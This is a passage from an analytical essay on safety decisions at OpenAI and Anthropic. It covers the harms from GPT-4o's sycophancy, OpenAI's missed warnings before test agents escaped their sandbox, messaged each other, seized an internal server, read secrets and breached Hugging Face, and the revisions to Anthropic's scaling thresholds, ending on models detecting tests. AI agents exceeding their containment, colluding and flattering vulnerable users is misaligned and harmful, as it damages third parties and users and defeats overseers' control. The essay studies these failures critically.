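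OpenAI's fast response counts in its favour, but its choice of replacement is more troubling. It went back to a version from late March that staff called GG, and told users that this version's behaviour was more balanced. Yet Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates, and that OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost recent gains in maths, science and coding.

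GG may well have been milder than HH, and returning to an even earlier version could have brought other faults. But OpenAI chose GG after the flattery had become a public embarrassment, so vague feedback from testers was no longer an excuse. If the reporting is right, the return to GG is a clearer example of a calculated risk than the original launch.

### What is known about harm

HH was available to all users for only a few days, but reports of harm cover a much longer period. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases don't establish how many of these crises would have happened anyway or which version of ChatGPT was involved.

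One of the people who died was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August. OpenAI acknowledged afterwards that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but the claim that ChatGPT caused his death remains an allegation.

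Seven more lawsuits followed in November. In one, Jacob Irwin of Wisconsin alleges that ChatGPT's praise for his theory of faster-than-light travel helped push him into a psychotic episode (Olson, 2025, *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers*).

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% expressed suicidal intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many people in a population that large would be ill whatever the chatbot told them, so the estimates measure how many vulnerable people an update can reach rather than how many it has harmed.

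### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

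Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The promise about blocking launches is especially hard to check because outsiders seldom hear about updates that staff cancel or delay.

Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, tested the models himself within days of the rollback. Adler (2025), in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, argues that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", but also asks what such tests would have shown. His subtitle, as listed in the *‘GPT-4 nonfiction’ directory*, describes his own results as "extremely weird", and he concluded that making AI behave was still a long way off. Adler had told Goldman that training a model not to flatter people might only teach it not to do so when "it'll be obvious". If so, a model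 could still flatter people after passing a company's new sycophancy test.

Adler later studied the transcript of Allan Brooks, a Toronto man with no history of mental illness. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger, and the delusion lasted about three weeks, according to Fortune (2025). Adler ran the conversation through automated classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released during its research with MIT. They rated more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement", Futurism reports. Adler chose an extreme case, and the figure would be more informative alongside one for ordinary conversations. But it shows that OpenAI had built a tool that could have flagged this conversation, though it is unclear whether the company was using it.

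Having a test for sycophancy is not enough to prevent it. Anthropic's test was about three years old when the company and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's models were more cautious but still regularly sycophantic, and sometimes confirmed delusions, according to Techzine (2025).

The best evidence of improvement is GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. It flattered users less and challenged delusional ideas more. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that it was better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT group also found that it did significantly better in simulated crises. These results suggest that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but they can't show whether a tester's doubts would now stop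 a launch.

The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the New York Times. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A growth target doesn't break any of the promises from May, but it gives staff a reason to welcome good results on the kind of metric on which HH had done well.

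OpenAI did disappoint some of its most devoted users. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had once kept GPT-4o available after they protested, but announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model on 13 February despite new objections. By then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, so retiring it hurt the company far less than holding back HH might have the previous April.

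## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI employees had been seeing signs of trouble since late May.

The models were working as agents, each using software tools to carry out a task without a person directing every step. The agents that broke in were taking evaluations of hacking ability, mainly one called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find out the most the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described what its staff saw and did.

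| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents in training left each other messages and reached the internet | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal software service failed under heavy use by agents | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, and took it offline |
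| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running again | Staff restarted the hacking evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No reported response |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs |
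| 20–21 July | Hugging Face's evidence matched OpenAI's | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public |

Nine days passed between the start of the break-in and the moment OpenAI connected it with its own models.

### What a team saw in May

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet, but it would be more exact to say that one team knew. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know that agents had been leaving each other messages. The company hasn't said which team noticed the behaviour, whom that team told, or what it thought the behaviour meant.

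Structural secrecy explains this fairly well. A team that trains models would probably see an agent getting onto the internet without permission as cheating, while a security team would see it as an intrusion. It was both, so neither team clearly had the job of reporting it to the other. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, writing that such behaviour doesn't always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

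The team may also have thought there was little to report. Reward hacking is common in training, and OpenAI says the vast majority of it involves finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. An agent that got online to look for a missing file would have resembled many harmless cases. If staff had grown used to agents breaking small rules, that would be normalization of deviance. But establishing this would require evidence of repeated exceptions that people discussed and accepted, and the public account includes only one observation and no later discussion of it.

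Motivated blindness is a poor explanation for what we know of this case, because the team noticed the warning signs. It might explain why nobody asked more questions, but there is no evidence about what team members stood to lose by asking.

### The alert of 27 June

The on-call staff who answered the June alert worked out that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move through the network. They still advised that stopping the run was "not required".

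Their decision is easier to defend than it first appears. ExploitGym tests a model's ability to hack software, so a model taking it will set off security tools. All the activity they had traced was inside OpenAI. The agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before, but responders seem to have discovered this only after the outage in July.

However, the on-call staff had found agents doing two things that the test environment was supposed to prevent. It was unclear how dangerous this was, but fairly clear that the agents had gone beyond their limits. In this respect the alert resembled the first burned O-ring on the space shuttle, because the O-rings were not supposed to burn at all and the agents were not supposed to exchange any messages.

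The words "not required" also suggest that the run would continue unless somebody could show a need to stop it. Under that default, on-call staff could have let it continue without any bias, because the evidence of danger was incomplete. They could also have been reluctant to interrupt their colleagues' work, and that reluctance could have biased how they read the evidence. Determining which explanation is right would require knowing what the staff were thinking.

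OpenAI has published almost nothing about why its staff missed the warnings. Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the technical report contains essentially no employee reasoning. Outside researchers can't fill the gap, because *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did in July but not the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own inquiry. Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that some of the people who worked on that inquiry have since lost their jobs at OpenAI.

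The on-call staff's findings don't seem to have been widely shared either. The staff identified the agents' message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI says that its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders handling the outage eight days later. This appears to be the second time that knowledge of the message board failed to spread within the company, and it is more surprising than the first because the people who knew were already responding to security alerts. But "not apparent" is vague, and could also describe leaders who had a note about the message board and didn't see why it mattered.

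### A repair and a quick restart

After the outage, responders could no longer treat the agents' behaviour as noise from a hacking test. They found that agents had taken over the failed service and created a permanent account on it. They rebuilt the service, closed the route the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. The alert had not led OpenAI to take the service offline. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI did so only after the service had failed.

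The hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents used the rebuilt service to reach the internet again, less than two days after it had come online.

Closing the hole was sensible, but it addressed only the software fault. The models had also shown that they would look for such faults and use them, and the repair did nothing about that. Lawrence Mulloy had responded in much the same way to the badly burned O-ring at NASA.

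The restart looks like a calculated risk that people took without knowing an important fact. The leaders knew that agents had seized a server, but they apparently didn't know that agents were sharing what they learned, so a trick one agent discovered could soon be available to many others. The seized server alone may have been reason enough to keep the evaluations off for longer than two days, but that is very hard to judge now that everyone knows what happened four days after the restart.

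### The week when OpenAI thought it might be a victim

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. It had already reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI learned partly by luck that its agents had breached Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody saw a link with Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found some Hugging Face passwords and access keys in files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

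Motivated blindness seems most plausible at this point. Less than two weeks after OpenAI caught its agents taking over a server, somebody carried out a highly automated attack on Hugging Face, a website full of AI models and test data. The idea that the two incidents were connected would have been extremely unwelcome at OpenAI, and people tend not to pursue unwelcome ideas.

But a person can only avoid connecting two facts if they know both, and it isn't clear that anyone did. The connection was also less obvious then than it is now. OpenAI describes the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorization. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. If other labs missed similar behaviour, OpenAI's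 staff were probably not unusually careless. They could still have had a motive to overlook the connection, since every lab has the same reason to hope that its own models aren't responsible.

### Two employees who emailed executives

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times saw the messages and described them on 29 September in an article that Business Standard also published, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees told the Times that the company added no security measures in response.

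The article says the executives ignored the two employees, but "overruled" is more accurate. The executives received the warning, understood it well enough to answer, and gave a reason for going ahead. If the reporting is right, they deliberately gave going ahead priority over the concern.

Self-serving bias may still have played a part, since an executive who wants to launch on time could sincerely underestimate the danger of thin monitoring. However, the reported answer was about the schedule, not whether the monitoring was good enough. It is closer to the Ford executives' comparison of the cost of lawsuits and repairs than to an auditor's honest misreading of the accounts.

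The emails are better evidence than the employees' memories of the GPT-4o launch, because people wrote them before the outcome was known. The people who wrote them had also identified a real gap in monitoring. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. It used them on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

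That estimate probably overstates the monitors' performance. OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident, so they were checking for behaviour the company already knew about. The monitors available in the spring might have done worse.

There are also reasons not to treat the emails as a prediction of the breach. The newspaper reported them only afterward, and we don't know how many other complaints the executives received about things that turned out fine. The research model that did most of the damage was never intended for release, so a launch date can't directly explain why nobody was watching it closely. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, though the agents ran a version without the usual protections. A deadline could have rushed some of the testing, but it wouldn't explain everything that went wrong with it.

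*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, cites employees who said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the everyday security decisions. That doesn't establish who answered the emails. Independent researchers also told the newspaper that OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports of other security flaws. Their accounts make it more likely that the reply to the two employees reflected a general priority rather than one badly chosen sentence.

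OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts promptly when outside researchers report a flaw. He also acknowledged that the company needed to improve its safety work faster. His reply describes the company's general practice and doesn't show whether the executives gave the two employees a good answer.

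### How many alerts came to nothing?

OpenAI has not said how many alerts like the one on 27 June its staff had handled before, or how many were harmless. Without those numbers, it is hard to say whether the on-call staff made a poor decision or an ordinary one that ended badly. If they had investigated dozens of similar alerts and found nothing serious, letting the run continue would have been natural.

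Which alerts count as similar also matters. Security tools probably flag a lot of scanning during hacking tests, and most of it may well be harmless. But the staff had looked beyond the original alert and found agents communicating through a channel they weren't supposed to have. If OpenAI is right that nobody had seen a group of agents attack anything before, the staff would have had few earlier cases to learn from, and so little basis for predicting whether the agents would cause harm.

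The right decision also depends on how much a pause and a breach would cost. Suppose, to use invented figures, that pausing a run for a day costs $100,000 in idle computers and lost work, and that a breach costs $50 million. If a pause would prevent the breach, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of one is above 1 in 500. Staff could pause 499 times unnecessarily and still be right to pause the next time. Pausing is much harder to justify if each pause lasts for weeks, or if alerts are so frequent that the company can hardly test its models. OpenAI needs such tests to decide what safeguards a model requires, so a pause can reduce safety as well as delay the schedule.

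An on-call engineer faces different incentives. A needless pause annoys colleagues immediately, and nobody gets credit for preventing a breach. The engineer may therefore want odds much higher than 1 in 500 before pausing, even without consciously putting the schedule ahead of safety.

OpenAI's technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's blog post of the same day says that they "should have". The report's wording is almost impossible to dispute, since any warning could have led someone to act. By writing "should have", OpenAI admits that staff fell short of a standard, but the post includes the same remark about hindsight and doesn't specify the signals. Neither document claims that an earlier response would have prevented the breach, although the headline of Constantin's article suggests that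 it would have.

The defence that the warnings look clear only in hindsight is a serious one for the late-May observation and the June alert, but much weaker for the emails. The two employees didn't need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to argue that models with reduced safeguards needed closer watching, and whoever replied reportedly didn't dispute the argument.

### Why OpenAI stopped when it did

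On 19 July, an internal alert led responders to stop the ExploitGym runs before anyone had linked the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI went much further after it discovered the link. By 23 July it had shut down work involving the whole family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

By then the public knew, because OpenAI had announced its role on 21 July, a day after working it out. The company deserves some credit for that, though it probably couldn't have kept its role secret for long. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, and the police were involved.

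OpenAI responded far more strongly in late July than it had after the outage, when it restarted the evaluations within two days. By late July, the agents had harmed another company, OpenAI understood their behaviour much better, and the events had drawn wide public attention. Any of these changes could explain the stronger response, and because they happened almost together, the dates alone can't show which mattered most.

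OpenAI's August training pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for customers. The company cited both the breach and the Astra results as reasons. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller tests, and delayed Astra's release. It says its safeguard work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

The Astra results are the best evidence that OpenAI would act without public exposure, since they came from its own tests and outsiders could not have known about them. Legal pressure does not convincingly explain the training pause. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach in the week of 24 August, several days after the company had announced that its largest run was on hold.

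Still, the Astra results arrived less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach. In June, its staff let a run continue because an alert didn't seem serious enough to stop it, but in August the company held back because it could not rule out a serious danger. The Astra finding was more serious, so the cases aren't fully comparable. But the most likely explanation is that the breach made OpenAI more willing to act on uncertain internal evidence, which is an improvement, though it came only after another company was harmed.

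OpenAI remained cautious into the autumn. On 17 September, Moon's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed further cases of concerning model behavior, and that the company doubted the industry could responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". By the end of that month, OpenAI had said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). The decision cancelled only that version, and OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra.

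### New rules for the next alert

Several of OpenAI's changes fairly directly address the failures of May, June and July. The company is writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must report, how serious each kind is, and which teams must respond. A team that saw agents exchanging messages would then have somewhere to report it. OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a run and who must approve a restart.

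The most important change reverses the burden of proof. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Staff confirmed on 27 June that the behaviour was real, so under this rule they would have had no grounds for letting the run continue.

That assumes the alert would have counted as one of the most severe, and somebody still has to decide which alerts qualify. OpenAI gives the violation of a critical security boundary as an example, which might or might not have covered what the staff saw in June. The rule should at least save time in clear cases. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the evaluation, while agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

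OpenAI now also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This seems close to what the two employees wanted. A manager in a hurry would now have to break a stated rule to go without monitoring, whereas before the breach they could leave it off.

The new procedures do less to address how the executives reportedly handled the emails. They cover how staff should pass a warning upwards and when to stop a run, but those two employees had already got their warning to the executives. OpenAI's executives can still understand a concern that no rule covers and decide that the launch date matters more.

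## How Anthropic judges its own safety thresholds

Anthropic tried to settle such conflicts long before a launch date could affect its decisions. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which described the abilities that would oblige it to add protections to a model or stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic was the first AI company to publish such a policy and that 11 others have followed. In theory, a rule written in advance limits self-serving bias, because people agree to it before they know which answer will suit them. But Anthropic still has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it can rewrite the threshold.

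### What crossing a threshold would trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets four thresholds, two for weapons and two for AI research. A model would reach the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would reach the higher one if it could substantially improve a state weapons programme. One research threshold applies to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the other to a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

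Each threshold required a set of protections called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Every model had to meet ASL-2. ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. A model at the lower weapons threshold needed all of ASL-3. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher needed only ASL-3's defences against theft, but Anthropic also had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. The company never defined ASL-4 in detail.

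Anthropic promised to treat a model as having crossed a safety threshold unless staff could show that it was well below it. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, by contrast, testing must first produce evidence of danger. If Anthropic couldn't provide the required protections, it would find temporary substitutes or withdraw the model. It would also pause training equally capable models until its defences against theft were good enough.

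One team at Anthropic tests the model and writes a report, and another team criticizes the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether to go ahead. Under version 2.2 of the policy, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, beforehand, but they didn't need either body's approval. Everyone who tested the model, criticized the report or made the decision therefore worked for the company that wanted to launch the model.

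### Acting on a danger nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, though it said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had warned that later models might.

The protections included classifiers, which are programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block help with weapons. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow a thief copying the model's weights and give staff a better chance of noticing. The classifiers used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The company accepted these drawbacks because of a danger it hadn't confirmed, much as OpenAI did with Astra the following year.

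This is good evidence that an unclear result can make a lab more careful. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution meant cancelling a launch, because the protections were ready and the company later described their cost as reasonable.

Anthropic also made the security standard easier to meet that month. Since 14 May 2025, ASL-3 has not required protection against theft by "sophisticated" insiders, a group that includes any employee who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The earlier exclusion covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to get help with weapons by tricking the model than by stealing it, and that the few employees who could steal it added little to the risk. The argument is reasonable, but it didn't depend on anything about Opus 4, and Anthropic made the change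 just as it needed to meet the standard. An essay posted shortly before the launch, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, criticized the company for loosening its promises. Anthropic did record the change in the policy's public changelog.

The protections also had a gap that nobody noticed for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic found that the platforms where contractors rate its models had no bioweapon filters. A scan flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the model's defences. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic's February 2026 risk assessment had not considered these platforms. Staff seem to have missed the gap because they hadn't looked for it, rather than because they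 misread a warning. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and said that it probably had other, similar problems it didn't know about.

### Asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague

By November 2025, Anthropic was running out of tests that could show its models were below the entry-level researcher threshold. It had decided beforehand that a model scoring under 0.6 on one set of research tasks would count as below the threshold, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. Anthropic therefore also relied on a survey of its own staff, and did so again for Claude Opus 4.6 three months later.

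| | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who answered | 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool | 16 technical staff, including lighter users |
| Rule set in advance | Threshold not crossed if under half say the model can replace a junior researcher and the median productivity boost is below threefold | None |
| First answers | None said it had crossed the threshold; two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 11 said replacement was unlikely within three months, 3 said likely, 2 said already possible |
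| Result Anthropic reported | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 |
| Median productivity gain | 100% | 100% |

For Opus 4.6, the survey was the main evidence. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that those tests could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic acknowledged in the model's system card, the safety document it publishes at launch, that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

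Five of the 16 people first said that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher or would be able to within three months. Some of their other answers didn't fit with this. For example, a person might also say that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

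METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed this evidence in the spring and found that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a no, although that person had never directly answered the question (METR, 2026). The accurate result was 15 people who doubted that the model met the threshold and one whose view was unknown.

Questioning only the people who gave alarming answers corrects mistakes in just one direction. Suppose that eight of 16 people think the model can replace a researcher, eight don't, and a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer to the one they meant. Eight people answer yes, two of them by mistake, and two people who think the model can replace a researcher answer no. Clarifying the question with everyone who said yes lowers the count to six, although the true number is eight.

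In Anthropic's survey this effect was probably small. If all five alarming answers were mistakes, five of the 16 staff (about 31%) misread the question. At that rate, one real believer would have had a 31% chance of answering "unlikely" by mistake, and the chance of two both doing so would have been about 10%. Selective follow-up is therefore unlikely to have hidden many believers, provided that those who changed their answers did so sincerely. METR worried that staff might feel more pressure in a direct conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the conversations, but nothing in them suggested strong pressure.

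The survey's wording was a bigger problem. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would still have reported 0 of 16. Staff could also see from the survey's title which safety decision it would inform, and the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for chances below 1%.

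METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. METR was not fully independent, since Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but Anthropic removed nothing from it.

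Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), also didn't expect the model to be dangerous. But he saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure in the survey. His concern is plausible, and Anthropic mentions no similar check on the 11 who answered "unlikely".

However, Anthropic published the first answers, so outsiders can criticize what it did with them. Those answers would also have passed the rule it set for Opus 4.5, because five out of 16 is less than half. By that standard, Anthropic didn't need the follow-up to reach its conclusion, though "0 of 16" sounds much more certain than "5 of 16".

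It is harder to tell whether Anthropic followed its policy, which required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as in a "gray zone" but decided that it had not crossed the threshold. The decision affected the official finding more than the protections, because Anthropic covered the two main requirements for a model over the threshold anyway. It already had the ASL-3 defences against theft, and on 10 February it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

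### The old wording and the new

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. The table compares version 2.2 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main promise | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections | To carry out the company's own plans; as for stricter industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
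| Research ability that matters | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| Unclear evidence | "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" | The research threshold applies "at the point where we determine that a model could" do this |
| Protections not ready | "we will restrict model deployment and further scaling" | Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant rivals have strong protections and it doesn't yet match them |
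| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, but the board and the Trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on the risks rivals already pose |

Version 2.2 had already used the two-years-in-one test for its higher research threshold, so the rewrite removed the lower threshold and kept the higher one. The rewrite also changed the burden of proof. Doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold used to be enough to trigger protections, but now Anthropic has to conclude that the model could do what the threshold describes. Anthropic still bears some of the burden, because it must publish regular Risk Reports explaining why it thinks its models are safe enough.

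Anthropic (2026) said that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. On the last point, it cited a finding by the research organization RAND that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". It also argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

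Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, since doing so could lead to very expensive protections or even a pause. The auditing experiments studied the same conflict of interest, but here it is raised by those arguing the company's side. Milder consequences should make an honest finding easier, but they also mean that the finding does less to protect anyone.

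### Did the standard move as models approached it?

The timing of Anthropic's threshold change gives critics a good argument. In its system card for Opus 4.6, the company predicted "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the entry-level researcher threshold. Within weeks, it replaced that threshold. In April it clarified, in what it described as a minor change, that the new threshold meant a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity would probably be easier.

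In July, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". It had been much less sure about Opus 4.6 in February, when the question was about substituting for an entry-level researcher. The two findings are therefore consistent, but a reader who compares only the conclusions would think the newer model was further from being dangerous.

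By then the company had revised the new policy four times, ending with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's August report defined the thresholds in more detail than before. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic repeatedly concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the February rewrite, then became more positive. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also note that the rewrite didn't lower any existing protections. They mainly worry that Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks now that it has dropped the promise to pause, and that others will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

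It is also debatable how firm the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. The exception based on rivals' actions had already widened. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency". From 2024, Anthropic could consider lowering its protections if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In 2026 Anthropic made the weaker protections its starting point and made stronger ones depend on what rivals did.

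### Telling drift from learning

Putting the revisions in order helps to separate drift from learning. Anthropic (2026) publishes a history of them with its reasons.

| Date | Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive independently no longer triggers stronger protections automatically | Looser | At the level first chosen, this ability didn't seem to require them |
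| October 2024 | The interval between full tests grows from three months to six | Looser | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Stricter | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes more insiders | Looser | Theft by a few employees adds little risk |
| February 2026 | Entry-level researcher threshold removed, and stronger protections become industry recommendations | Looser | Unclear tests, slow governments and the behaviour of rivals |
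| February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports, including on some models used only inside the company | Stricter | To make its decisions more open and accountable |

Anthropic has mostly loosened its policy on how much protection a model needs, but it has tightened the policy on what the company must disclose. In April 2026, for instance, it gave the Trust the power to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Better disclosure helps outsiders notice a bad decision, but it doesn't prevent Anthropic from making one.

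The changes on self-copying and insiders look most like learning, because they at least rest on arguments that a particular danger was smaller than the policy had assumed. The change to the testing interval is harder to classify. Anthropic doubled the interval after missing the three-month deadline by three days. Rushed tests are a real problem, but a company that was getting careless might have made the same change.

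Reduced danger was not among the main reasons for the February rewrite, so learning about the danger doesn't explain it well. Ethical drift doesn't fit very well either, because Anthropic made a large change all at once and explained it publicly. The rewrite looks more like a calculated risk, based on the belief that the world is safer if Anthropic keeps up with its rivals. Self-serving bias could easily affect that belief, since people at every lab have a reason to believe the same about their own lab.

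Anthropic could make it easier to tell whether a changed threshold reflects learning by still judging each new model by the old threshold as well as the new one. If it said that a model could replace an entry-level researcher and explained why that was acceptable, outsiders could assess the reasoning. If it found just before a launch that the model had crossed a threshold, that would also be a sign of learning, because the finding would be so inconvenient.

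### When a model suspects a test

Even a fixed threshold is hard to apply if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability METR calls "evaluation awareness". The problem became much more noticeable with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026.

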